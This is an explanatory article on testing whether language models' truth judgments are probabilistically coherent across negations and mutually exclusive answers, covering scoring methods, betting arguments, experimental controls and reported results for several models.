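# Testing language model truth judgments with negations and mutually exclusive alternatives

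## Truth queries and the rules their probabilities should obey

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. When the passage ends with a statement and the question of whether it is true, these include probabilities for "true" and "false". Researchers often interpret the probability of "true" as the model's credence in the statement, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

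If the number a model gives a statement is a credence, it has to obey the rules of probability. A model that gives a statement 0.7 has to give its negation 0.3. When at most one of several answers can be right, their numbers cannot add up to more than 1. Anyone can check whether a model follows these rules without knowing the right answers, even for questions that nobody has settled.

### From next-token probabilities to a score

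Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a given text, the model computes a number for each token, its logit, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponentials are all positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To score a claim, researchers can look at the probabilities for the first token of the answer and stop there.

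A truth query is a prompt that presents one statement or proposed answer and asks whether it is true. A form that later papers still use comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. With a geography question filled in, it looks like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
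Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The Anthropic group arrived at this form after first giving their models ordinary multiple-choice questions. They found that the largest models' probabilities for the lettered options matched how often those options were right. But a model that sees all the options only has to compare them, and the group wanted to know whether it could judge each option independently. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", the models became much less accurate. So they asked about one answer at a time, compared the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)", and named the resulting score P(True).

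Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, write the score out as a ratio and credit it to Kadavath and colleagues:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

Inside the ratio, the two symbols stand for raw token probabilities, but researchers also call the whole ratio P(True). Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over other tokens, such as line breaks and opening words like "The". The ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. As *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) explains for the similar case of answer letters, the division removes the probability on tokens outside the answer set and leaves only the split within it.

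When each answer is a single token, the softmax denominator cancels and the ratio becomes exp(z(True)) / (exp(z(True)) + exp(z(False))). This equals σ(z(True) − z(False)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives about 0.99.

Papers differ in details that can change the score. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) takes the largest logit among "True" and "true", each with and without a leading space, and does the same for "False". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the different spellings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) omits the division, on the grounds that the runner-up tokens had negligible probability.

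All of these are first-token readouts. The main alternative is a verbalized readout, in which the model writes its probability as a number. First-token readouts can fail with models that reason at length before they answer, because the first token may be the start of the reasoning rather than a verdict. Experimenters often switch the reasoning off to avoid this, but then they are testing the model in a different mode from the one many people use.

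Because of the division, the scores for "true" and "false" always sum to one within a single query. This would hold even for a program that produced its logits at random, so it is not evidence of consistent belief. We can then ask the model a second question, whether it is true that Sydney is *not* the capital of Australia. If s is the score of the original claim and n is the score of its negation, the first query yields s for "true" and 1 − s for "false", and the second yields n and 1 − n. Answering "false" to the first question amounts to the same judgment as answering "true" to the second, so 1 − s should equal n. The formula does not guarantee this, because the model computes the two numbers in separate runs, from different texts.

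### What the probability axioms require

Textbooks usually state the axioms of probability for events. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, state them for sentences, which suits truth queries better. A probability, on their definition, assigns every sentence a number that is not negative, under two conditions:

- A sentence that is true in every possible case has probability 1.
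- If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

In a negation pair, which consists of a claim and its exact denial, the claim's probability s and the negation's probability n must sum to 1. The two cannot both be true, so by the second condition the probability of "the claim or its negation" is s + n. That combined sentence is true whatever the facts are, so by the first condition its probability is 1.

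Claims are exclusive if at most one of them can be true. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", "… is Melbourne" and "… is Perth" are exclusive. Applying the second condition repeatedly shows that their probabilities add up to the probability that one of the three is true. By the negation rule, this total is at most 1, since the negation's probability cannot be negative. The total may be far less than 1. A model that gives each of these cities 0.02 breaks no rule, since the capital can be a city not on the list.

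Claims are exhaustive if at least one of them must be true. A set of claims that is both exclusive and exhaustive is a partition. Exactly one claim in a partition is true, so the scores must sum to 1. The smallest useful partition is a claim and its negation. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses a partition of three claims about a pair of sentences: the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

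Whether answers exclude each other often depends on facts as well as logic. Australia has one capital, but South Africa has three, and a model unsure how many capitals a country has could reasonably give two cities a combined probability above 1. Li and colleagues therefore state in every prompt that exactly one of the three labels applies. Differently worded answers can also mean the same thing. "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" do not exclude each other, so adding their scores would count the same possibility twice. To avoid this, Matta and colleagues group answers with the same meaning before they apply the rule.

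A set of scores is coherent if one probability distribution could have produced them all. The three constraints are necessary for coherence, and they are also sufficient when the scores cover only one group of claims. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for three mutually exclusive claims are coherent because a distribution can give the claims those probabilities and assign the remaining 0.1 to "none of them". In a partition, one of the claims must be true, so "none of them" has probability zero and the scores must sum to exactly 1.

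### Why incoherent scores are a problem

The classic argument for these rules treats credences as prices. A ticket pays 1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence 0.7 in the claim considers 0.70 a fair price to buy or sell the ticket. If the same agent has credence 0.6 in the negation, it will buy a ticket on the claim for 0.70 and one on the negation for 0.60.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
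|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the claim returns | 1 | 0 |
| Ticket on the negation returns | 0 | 1 |
| Price of both tickets | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Net result | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The agent pays 1.30 for two tickets that together return 1, and loses 0.30 however the facts turn out. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two credences had been 0.4 and 0.3, the other side would buy the tickets from the agent, who would collect 0.70 and owe 1.

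Bets also show why the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can total less than 1 but not more. An agent that buys tickets on three such claims at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 spends 1.20 and gets back at most 1. If the prices total only 0.6, someone who buys all three tickets from the agent gains 0.40 if one of the claims is true and loses 0.60 if none is. The agent is sure to lose this bet only if one of the claims has to be true.

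The general result, named after the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, is that someone can arrange a sure loss exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. His classic statement of the theory is *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937). A short proof shows that a coherent agent is safe from a sure loss. If all the prices come from one distribution, then every ticket has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any finite combination of tickets bought and sold. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected profit, which is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this part of the result to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

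The economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that once a language model's answers pass the full check, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is incoherent. The full check must cover every logical relation among the claims. A model can pass on negation pairs and still give mutually exclusive answers probabilities that sum to more than 1.

The betting argument has well-known weaknesses. An agent can refuse to bet, and a careless bookmaker could take the wrong side and give an incoherent agent a sure gain. The danger of losing money is therefore not a very convincing reason to be coherent. A better reason, close to how de Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey saw it, is that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency. In the example above, the agent's credence of 0.7 in the claim implies a price of 0.30 for a ticket on the negation, but its credence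 in the negation implies a price of 0.60 for the same ticket.

That complaint applies to software that never bets. Li and colleagues describe automated systems that act when a probability passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, and "the evidence supports the claim" scored 0.7 while "the evidence does not support the claim" scored 0.6, such a system would accept both statements, and its next action would depend on which question its designer wrote. By a separate theorem, any incoherent scores can be replaced with coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the truth is. The arithmetic cannot settle the harder question of whether these rules apply to a language model's scores at all.

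### Coherence and calibration

Kadavath and colleagues judged their scores by another standard, calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true across many cases, so 70 percent of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true. Coherence concerns only how a model's scores fit together, so a coherent model can still be badly wrong. For example, if it gives 0.9 to every false claim and 0.1 to every true negation, each pair sums to one. A calibrated model can also contradict itself. If 60 percent of its answers are right and it scores every answer at 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but three rival answers to one question receive 1.8 in total.

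The second example adapts a constant predictor that Matta and colleagues use to argue against calibration as a sole standard. The set used to establish calibration in that example left out the rival answers. Including both sides of every question would ensure that a calibrated model's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to one on average, but individual pairs could still be wrong. Suppose a model judges five claims and their negations, ten statements in all. For three of the pairs, it gives 0.8 to the true statement and 0.2 to the false one. It gives 0.8 to both statements in the fourth pair and 0.2 to both in the fifth. Four of the five statements scored at 0.8 are true, and so is one of the five scored at 0.2, so calibration is perfect. The pair sums also average exactly one, but the last two pairs sum to 1.6 and 0.4, and only comparing each claim with its own negation reveals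 these errors.

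## How the tests are built and scored

In a coherence test, an experimenter writes claims with a known logical relation, presents each one to the model in a fresh context, reads a score from each reply, and compares the sum of the scores with the sum that probability theory requires. If a supposed negation is not exact, or two supposedly exclusive claims can both be true, the required sum changes and a coherent model will seem to fail.

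Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the procedure for questions about future events. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and had a language model write the negation of each. They then used a second model call to reject any pair in which one question did not negate the other. Forecasting questions need this check because each comes with detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and the negation has to reverse those rules as well as the question's title.

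### Writing an exact negation

The scores of two claims must sum to one only if exactly one has to be true. Philosophers call such claims contradictories. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. "The film is good" and "The film is bad" are contraries, so a model can consistently give them scores of 0.3 and 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes several ways an English sentence can fail to be the exact denial of another.

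| Claim | Faulty negation | Problem | Exact negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | The film is bad | A mediocre film is neither | The film is not good |
| Everybody left | Everybody didn't leave | It can mean that nobody left, or only that somebody stayed | Not everybody left |
| The king of France is bald | The king of France is not bald | France has no king | It is not the case that France has a king who is bald |
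| Chris is unhappy | Chris is happy | Chris may be neither | Chris is not unhappy |

"Everybody didn't leave" is ambiguous because the scope of "not", meaning how much of the sentence it applies to, is unclear. Sentences about the king of France falsely presuppose that France has a king. On Bertrand Russell's analysis, "The king of France is not bald" can mean that France has a king and he has hair, which is as false as "The king of France is bald". Peter Strawson held that without a king, the question of truth does not arise for either sentence. On both views, a model could reasonably give both sentences low scores.

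A model can misread even an exact negation. People often take "not happy" to mean "rather unhappy", and a model trained on their writing may do the same. It would then give "not happy" too little probability, and the probabilities of "happy" and "not happy" would sum to less than one. Similarly, the double negative "Chris is not unhappy" is true of someone in a neutral mood, but a model that cancels the two negatives will treat it as "Chris is happy" and score it too low. Claims with no middle ground, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", avoid most of these problems.

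Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because English speakers can hear "Is the label not X?" as a leading question. They renamed one dataset's labels from yes, no and maybe to affirmative, negative and inconclusive, which avoided the question "Is the label not no?".

A model can still overlook a "not", even in a well-formed question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, kept only negated questions that were grammatical, unambiguous and otherwise true to the original's meaning. They wrote each in four forms, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". Across eight models, between 37 and 71 percent of correct answers to the original questions stayed the same when the question was negated, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?". These were open questions, so the rates do not carry over to truth queries,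 but they mean that a model may fail a negation pair because it misread the "not" rather than because its credences conflict.

### Writing exclusive and exhaustive options

A person has only one birth year, so "She was born in 1980" and "She was born in 1990" are mutually exclusive. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses birth years as its standard example. Cities of residence would not work, because a person can have lived in both Paris and Rome, and a model could correctly give each claim a confidence of 0.9. Asking for the city of birth instead makes the options mutually exclusive.

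Checking rival answers by hand is impractical when a model generates them, as in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method. Their method uses a second model to estimate whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A rival counts for less in the total if it repeats another rival or does not contradict the main claim.

Exclusive options may leave out the right answer. If Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are the only options for Australia's capital, the test can detect only totals that are too high. To detect totals that are too low, the experimenter has to add a fourth claim, "The capital is none of these", so that exactly one claim is true. The drawback is that this claim is itself a long negation, and the Anthropic group had already seen accuracy fall when "none of the above" was added to the options.

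Some researchers avoid the extra claim by making sure the list covers every case. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, used a dataset of customer requests with 150 possible labels and dropped the requests that fit none of them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin accepted that their lists may be incomplete and treated any total below 1 as if it were 1.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took exam questions with four options, one of them correct, and asked for the model's confidence in each option in turn. A model that sees only one option cannot know that the answer must be among the four, so it can reasonably reserve some probability for other answers. Unless the prompt lists all four options, only a total confidence above 1 is a clear violation.

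### Why each claim gets its own query

A single question that lists all the options would be simpler, but it can't test whether the model's probabilities sum to one, because the software divides each by their total, just as it does with "true" and "false" in a single truth query. Joy found that probabilities that sum to one within each question can still be inconsistent between questions. He gave the same texts to two classifiers, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Laya, an open model. Each model chose among broad categories in one question and among fine labels in another, and every set of probabilities summed to one, apart from rounding. A broad category should receive the combined probability of its fine labels, but on a scale from 0 for agreement to 1 for no overlap, the average mismatch was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya, depending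 on the dataset.

When several truth queries share a conversation, a model that has just written 0.7 for a claim can write 0.3 for the negation by subtraction, whatever it would have given the negation on its own. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured this effect by asking the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events. With one event per session, the answers were measurably incoherent. When a single query listed all 14, the incoherence fell to about what rounding would produce. Asking for an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events that had a looser logical relation made the answers less coherent than asking about each alone.

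Andrews and Sarkar take the result with all 14 events as a sign that models may be able to forecast more coherently when a prompt makes them reason across related events. That ability is useful, but a coherence test is meant to check whether the model has fixed credences, which would make its answers consistent even if it saw each question alone. Separate sessions are also closer to ordinary use, in which different people ask related questions without sharing a context.

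Putting related questions in one request does not always affect the answers. Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions, first in one request and then in ten separate requests. The answers differed by 0.0116 on average, about the same as the 0.0118 difference from repeating an identical request.

The prompts in a set should be identical except for the claim. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Across six models, P(True) was on average 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. If an experimenter lets a model answer a question and then puts three competing answers in the user's messages, the total confidence across the four answers mixes two conditions that produce different scores.

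### Scoring the violations

Suppose a model reads a vague report of a football match that ended in a home win, a draw or an away win. Six truth queries, one for each claim and one for each negation, give these invented scores:

| Claim | Claim's score s | Negation's score n | s + n − 1 | Same side of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.30 | Yes, both above |
| Draw | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Yes, both below |
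| Away win | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | No |

The mean absolute violation is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, which here is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.00)/3, or about 0.17. The signed deviation is the average with the signs kept, which is (0.30 − 0.20 + 0.00)/3, or about +0.03. A positive value means that the pairs receive too much probability in total. Because errors of opposite sign cancel, as the two large ones nearly do here, the signed deviation shows a lean towards "true" or "false" but is a poor measure of how coherent the model is.

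The same-side rate is the share of pairs with both scores above 0.5 or both below it. In this table, it is two out of three. A program with a threshold of 0.5 accepts both sides of such a pair or rejects both. The rate ignores the size of the error. Scores of 0.51 and 0.51 count as a failure even though their sum exceeds 1 by only 0.02, but scores of 0.95 and 0.45 don't, even though their sum exceeds 1 by 0.40.

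Total confidence is the sum of the scores for the mutually exclusive claims, here 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.40. The match had exactly one of the three results, so the scores should add up to 1, and the total is 0.40 too high. "Away win" passes the negation check, but its 0.30 still contributes to the excess.

All these measures treat an error of 0.10 alike wherever it falls. Paleka and colleagues object that a negation pair scored 0.5 and 0.6 is then as bad as one scored 0.89 and 0.01. In the second pair, the negation's score implies that the claim is 99 percent likely, and the claim's own score leaves eleven times as much room for it to be false. They derive a different measure from bets with logarithmic payoffs. For a negation pair it is

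−2 log(√(s(1 − n)) + √((1 − s)n)),

which gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. They count a check as failed from 0.01 upwards, so a pair has to be about as far off as 0.5 and 0.6. A forecasting system may say 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next, and they see no reason to reject it for that.

### Arbitrage profit

Total confidence and the sum of a negation pair each test one logical relation, whereas Andrews and Sarkar use a single number that covers every logical relation in a set of claims. They treat the model's probabilities as ticket prices and compute the largest profit per ticket traded that a bettor could guarantee. The home-win pair has the same prices as the earlier Dutch book, 0.70 and 0.60, so the bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.30 on two tickets, or 0.15 per ticket.

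The arbitrage profit also measures how far the scores are from coherence. Lowering both scores by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes the pair coherent, and changing both by less than 0.15 cannot. In general, the arbitrage profit is the smallest amount x such that changing each score by at most x can make the set coherent.

To see why, let p(i) be the score of claim i, and let b(i) be the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, negative if the bettor sells. Let M(i, j) be 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The arbitrage profit is

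max over b of min over j of Σ b(i) × (M(i, j) − p(i)),

where the absolute values of the b(i) add up to at most 1. The proof has three steps:

1. The profit in the worst outcome equals the lowest expected profit under any probability distribution over the outcomes, since an average is never below the worst case.
2. By the minimax theorem, the order of the two choices does not matter. We can fix the distribution first and let the bettor respond to it.
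3. A distribution gives each claim a coherent probability q(i), so the expected profit is Σ b(i) × (q(i) − p(i)). The bettor's best response is to put the whole stake on the claim with the largest gap between q(i) and p(i), and the profit is the size of that gap.

What remains is to choose the coherent probabilities that make the largest gap as small as possible, which is the distance described above.

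The arbitrage profit for all six football scores together is 0.20. The bettor sells tickets on "home win" at 0.70 and "away win" at 0.30 and buys one on "not a draw" at 0.40, taking in a net 0.60. After a draw no ticket pays, and after either other result the bettor pays out 1 and receives 1. The bettor therefore keeps the 0.60 whatever the result, which is 0.20 for each of the three tickets. The nearest coherent set of scores is 0.50 for a home win, 0.40 for a draw and 0.10 for an away win, and it moves no score by more than 0.20.

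The worst negation pair alone gives an arbitrage profit of 0.15, and the three results without their negations give 0.40/3, or about 0.13. Adding claims can raise the profit but never lower it, so models can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions.

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to forecasts of stock returns. They showed the models 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in some range. They partitioned the possible returns into four bins, which yield 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. These events form seven complementary pairs. The models wrote out their probabilities (a verbalized readout) to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

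GPT-OSS-120B had an average profit of 0.0021 over 100 combinations of stock and date. This is a small error, since on average no probability had to move by more than about a fifth of a percentage point to make the probabilities coherent. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the 15 models, averaged 0.1994, nearly 100 times as much. The models differed far less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

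Coherence also depended on what else was in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or that a phone battery was at 70 percent. The worst notes, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent, raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. A company headline and a set of forecasting instructions also reduced coherence, while a table of how often past returns had fallen in each bin improved it.

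Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced more incoherence than questions about one. This could be partly because there were more questions, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size and found that those with tighter logical links still scored worse. All of these prompt experiments used one model and one subject. The size of the effects may well differ with other models or subjects, but the results are reason enough to distrust a coherence score based on a single prompt.

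### Ruling out other explanations

Factors other than conflicting credences or a difference in coherence can produce violations and make two models differ. Li and colleagues checked for four such explanations when they compared Jev with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B.

The simplest is noise. Identical requests to a hosted model can return slightly different scores, and random variation alone will push s + n away from 1. Li and colleagues put every question to Jev twice and computed a noise floor, the violation that a perfectly coherent system with the same variation would show. For one pair it is

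|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2,

where the subscripts mark the first and second run. The division by √2 is there because the difference between two noisy sums varies more than one noisy sum does. If the home-win pair scored 0.70 and 0.60 on the first run and 0.68 and 0.59 on the second, the floor would be 0.03/√2, or about 0.02, far below the violation of 0.30. Jev's average violation was about five times its floor. Averaging repeated answers is another way to remove noise, but it helps only if the answers vary. Andrews and Sarkar gained little from it, since 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests seven frontier models on a related rule, likewise traces persistent incoherence to particular items and finds it unrelated to how long the models reasoned.

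A model may also look more coherent simply because it is more confident, since putting nearly all its scores close to 0 or 1 leaves little room for small errors. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 253 of 480 pairs where the two systems' scores for the original claim were within 0.10 of each other. The gap between the systems was as large as before.

The third check compared two readouts from Qwen3.8-27B, first-token probabilities and verbalized probabilities, which erred in opposite directions. A result from one readout may therefore depend on the way of asking as much as on the model. The check also measured how much first-token probability fell on "yes" and "no" before the division. If that share is small, the ratio reflects only a small part of the model's output. Dropping the pairs where it was below 0.8 hardly changed the result.

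Two of the labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already express a denial, so "not contradiction" is a double negative. The gap between the systems grew without these labels, so misread double negatives can't be its cause.

### Adding a paraphrase control

Li and colleagues wrote each negation in only one way and acknowledge that they had no paraphrase control. A negated question differs from the original in wording as well as in meaning. If any rewording shifts a model's scores by 0.06, a negation violation of 0.06 is not evidence of a problem specific to negation. Rewording may account for part of Jev's violations, which averaged 0.064. Its scores for two phrasings of the same denial, "not X" and "either Y or Z", differed by 0.060. Li and colleagues also cite an independent audit of Jev in which negation violations were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

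The missing control needs two wordings of each claim and two of each negation. Paleka and colleagues already test paraphrases alongside negations and require equivalent questions to receive equal probabilities. To compare the effects of rewording and negation on one scale, we can reuse the noise-floor formula with a second wording in place of a second run. Suppose that rewording moves the home-win score from 0.70 to 0.62 and its negation from 0.60 to 0.52. The sum of the two scores falls from 1.30 to 1.14, so the wording floor is 0.16/√2, or about 0.11. The original violation of 0.30 is well above this floor, but a violation of 0.10 would be below it.

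CondaQA is a set of questions about passages that contain a negation. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), each passage comes with a paraphrase, a version in which the negation has a different scope, and a version without the negation. A model that handles negation well should give the same answer for the paraphrase as for the original, and change its answer for the other two versions only where the edits change the facts.

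A large wording floor still counts against the model, because equivalent claims must have equal probabilities in any coherent set. The control helps locate the fault. Matta and colleagues argue that a violation can come from incoherent beliefs or from scores that do not accurately reflect them. They attribute the failure to the beliefs if the scores stay steady under paraphrase but still break the sum rules. That inference is only as reliable as the paraphrase test, and some scores stay steady for a trivial reason.

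### Saturated scores

A model can pass consistency tests trivially if its scores are saturated, meaning crowded near 0 or 1. Matta and colleagues found that Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, gave nearly all its answers extreme scores under both readouts. A model that answers 1.0 to almost everything automatically passes a paraphrase test. Under the product rule, the probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Such a model also passes a test of this rule, because 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0.

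Mutually exclusive answers expose such a model. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up one score per group. The scores for each question should total 1, but the totals missed by an average of 4.1 with first-token scores and 5.1 with verbalized scores. Because a total can't be below 0, misses this large must come from questions where several incompatible answers each scored close to 1. A third method scores each answer by its share of the 16 samples, so its totals equal 1 by construction.

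An uninformative model can also pass. Li and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy all their checks by giving 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X" for every item, so they also report how often each system's highest-scoring label was correct.

With negation pairs, the meaning of the average violation depends on how saturated the scores are. Suppose one model scores 90 pairs at 0.99 and 0.01, and gives 0.99 to both sides of the other 10. Its mean absolute violation is 0.098. A second model gives 0.55 to both sides of all 100 pairs, so its mean violation is 0.10. The averages are almost identical, but the first model flatly contradicts itself on a tenth of the pairs and is coherent on the rest, while the second leans slightly towards "true" on every statement and never distinguishes a claim from its negation. Their same-side rates are 10 percent and 100 percent.

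## Measured results for a claim and its negation

When researchers test a language model on a claim and its negation, the sum of the two scores differs from one by an average of between almost zero and about a third of the scale. Some of that range comes from differences between models. Much of the rest comes from how the scores are obtained, the kind of claim, and what else is in the model's context.

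### Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs

Li and colleagues measured several of these influences in one experiment with 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, which gave 480 negation pairs. A hundred items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other 60 came from PubMedQA, where the task is to answer a research question with yes, no or maybe, based on passages from a biomedical paper.

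Jev received each question in a separate request. Qwen3.8-27B answered the same questions with reasoning switched off, once with a first-token readout and once with a verbalized one.

| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Signed deviation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
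| "Yes" to both claims | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| "No" to both claims | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

The 95 percent confidence intervals of the three averages do not overlap. In four cases out of ten, a program that applied a threshold of 0.5 to Qwen's first-token scores would reject both the claim that a label applies and the claim that it does not.

Qwen's written probabilities are wrong less often than Jev's, but by much more. Seven in ten of them were exactly 0.95 or 0.05, and giving 0.95 to both a claim and its negation produces an error of 0.90. If all 57 pairs with both scores on the same side of 0.5 had errors that large, they would account for 0.107 of Qwen's average error of 0.122. Jev's errors are mostly small and in one direction. Its mean violation is barely larger than its signed deviation, so most of its error is a consistent bias towards "yes".

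Jev's advantage over the first-token readout held in every check. The gap was 0.229 on all pairs, 0.229 on the pairs where the two systems gave the claim similar scores, and 0.328 without the double-negative labels. Nineteen of the PubMedQA items belong to a public benchmark that Jev's developer may have used for tuning, but the gap was slightly smaller on those items (0.218) than on the other 41 (0.241).

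How the experimenters read Qwen's answer made the largest difference. Jev's lead shrank to 0.058, about a quarter of its original size, when they used Qwen's written probabilities.

The experiment had no paraphrase control, so it is less clear how much of Jev's own violation is due to negation. The size of the violation also depends on the material. Other audits of Jev that Li and colleagues cite found average violations of 0.016 on topic classification and 0.045 on 48 examples where Jev acted as a judge.

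### How violations vary with confidence and label

Jev's violations were larger when it was less confident. They averaged 0.142 when its score for the claim was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when the score was at least 0.4 away from 0.5. Scores near 0 and 1 leave less room for error, but the drop also appeared on a log-odds scale, which spreads those scores out. Of the 31 pairs where Jev answered "yes" to both the claim and its negation, 22 were in the least confident group.

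Violations in Qwen's first-token scores do not fall steadily as confidence rises. They averaged 0.296, 0.333 and 0.272 from the least to the most confident group. Even in the most confident group, Qwen answered "no" to both the claim and its negation in 26 percent of pairs. It can give almost no probability to a label and still answer "no" when asked whether the label does not apply. Confidence is therefore some protection against incoherence for users of Jev, but not for users of Qwen's first-token scores.

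On ChaosNLI, Qwen's first-token violations tended to be larger for items where people's judgments disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.45. For Jev, the correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

Qwen's first-token violation varied widely by label. It was 0.477 for "entailment", which means that one sentence implies the other. Qwen gave an average score of 0.11 to the claim that this label applied and 0.42 to the denial, so the two scores fell short of the required total of 1 by nearly half. For "contradiction" the violation was 0.105, about the same as Jev's 0.100, which was Jev's worst result on any label. Averaged over all labels, Qwen's first-token violation was 4.6 times Jev's, but the ratio ranged from about 1 for "contradiction" to about 11 for "affirmative".

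The two systems gave similar rankings of which labels were likely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between their scores, but the sizes of their violations had a correlation of only 0.18. Most of the incoherence therefore cannot come from a shared set of difficult items.

### Earlier tests with written probabilities

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using consistency tests to find mistakes when nobody can check the answers. One test used 175 forecasting questions and their negations, such as whether more than half of the US Senate would be women in 2035 and whether half or less would be. They left out questions that would be settled before 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had already read the answer. They had the models reason in writing before giving a probability, and took the median of several runs.

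GPT-3.5-turbo's average violation was 0.34, and 52.6 percent of its pairs had violations above 0.2. GPT-4 did much better, with an average of 0.10 and 10.9 percent of pairs above 0.2. In a second experiment, the prompt told the models to write the opposite question first and then answer both. With this prompt, GPT-4's average violation fell to 0.06, and its share of pairs above 0.2 fell to 2.9 percent. But its average violation on paraphrased questions rose from 0.13 to 0.17, so the prompt did not improve consistency in general.

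Fluri and colleagues expected more capable models to be more consistent, and GPT-4's scores fit that expectation on most of their checks. Training a model to forecast better does not always make it more consistent on negation. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions improved Qwen3-8B's results on most of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, but its average negation violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on their logarithmic measure. A model that gave a claim and its negation a probability of 0.60 each would score about 0.043, and one that gave them 0.62 each would score about 0.063.

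Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, compared several readouts on deliberately uncertain claims. They had GPT-4o write claims with a specified probability of being true, from 10 to 90 percent, and then write the negation of each. They checked the results by hand, kept 517 claims, and used 117 of them to choose a prompt. They tested six models on the other 400 and GPT-4o on 100 of those.

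The direct readout was the average of five probabilities the model wrote. A second readout added the instruction "Let's think step by step". In a third, the model wrote arguments for and against the claim and rated their strength, and a formula combined the ratings into one score. The table gives the percentage of claim-negation pairs whose sum differed from 1 by more than 0.10.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Arguments |
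|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 76.5 | 82.2 | 73.5 |
| Mixtral | 77.5 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
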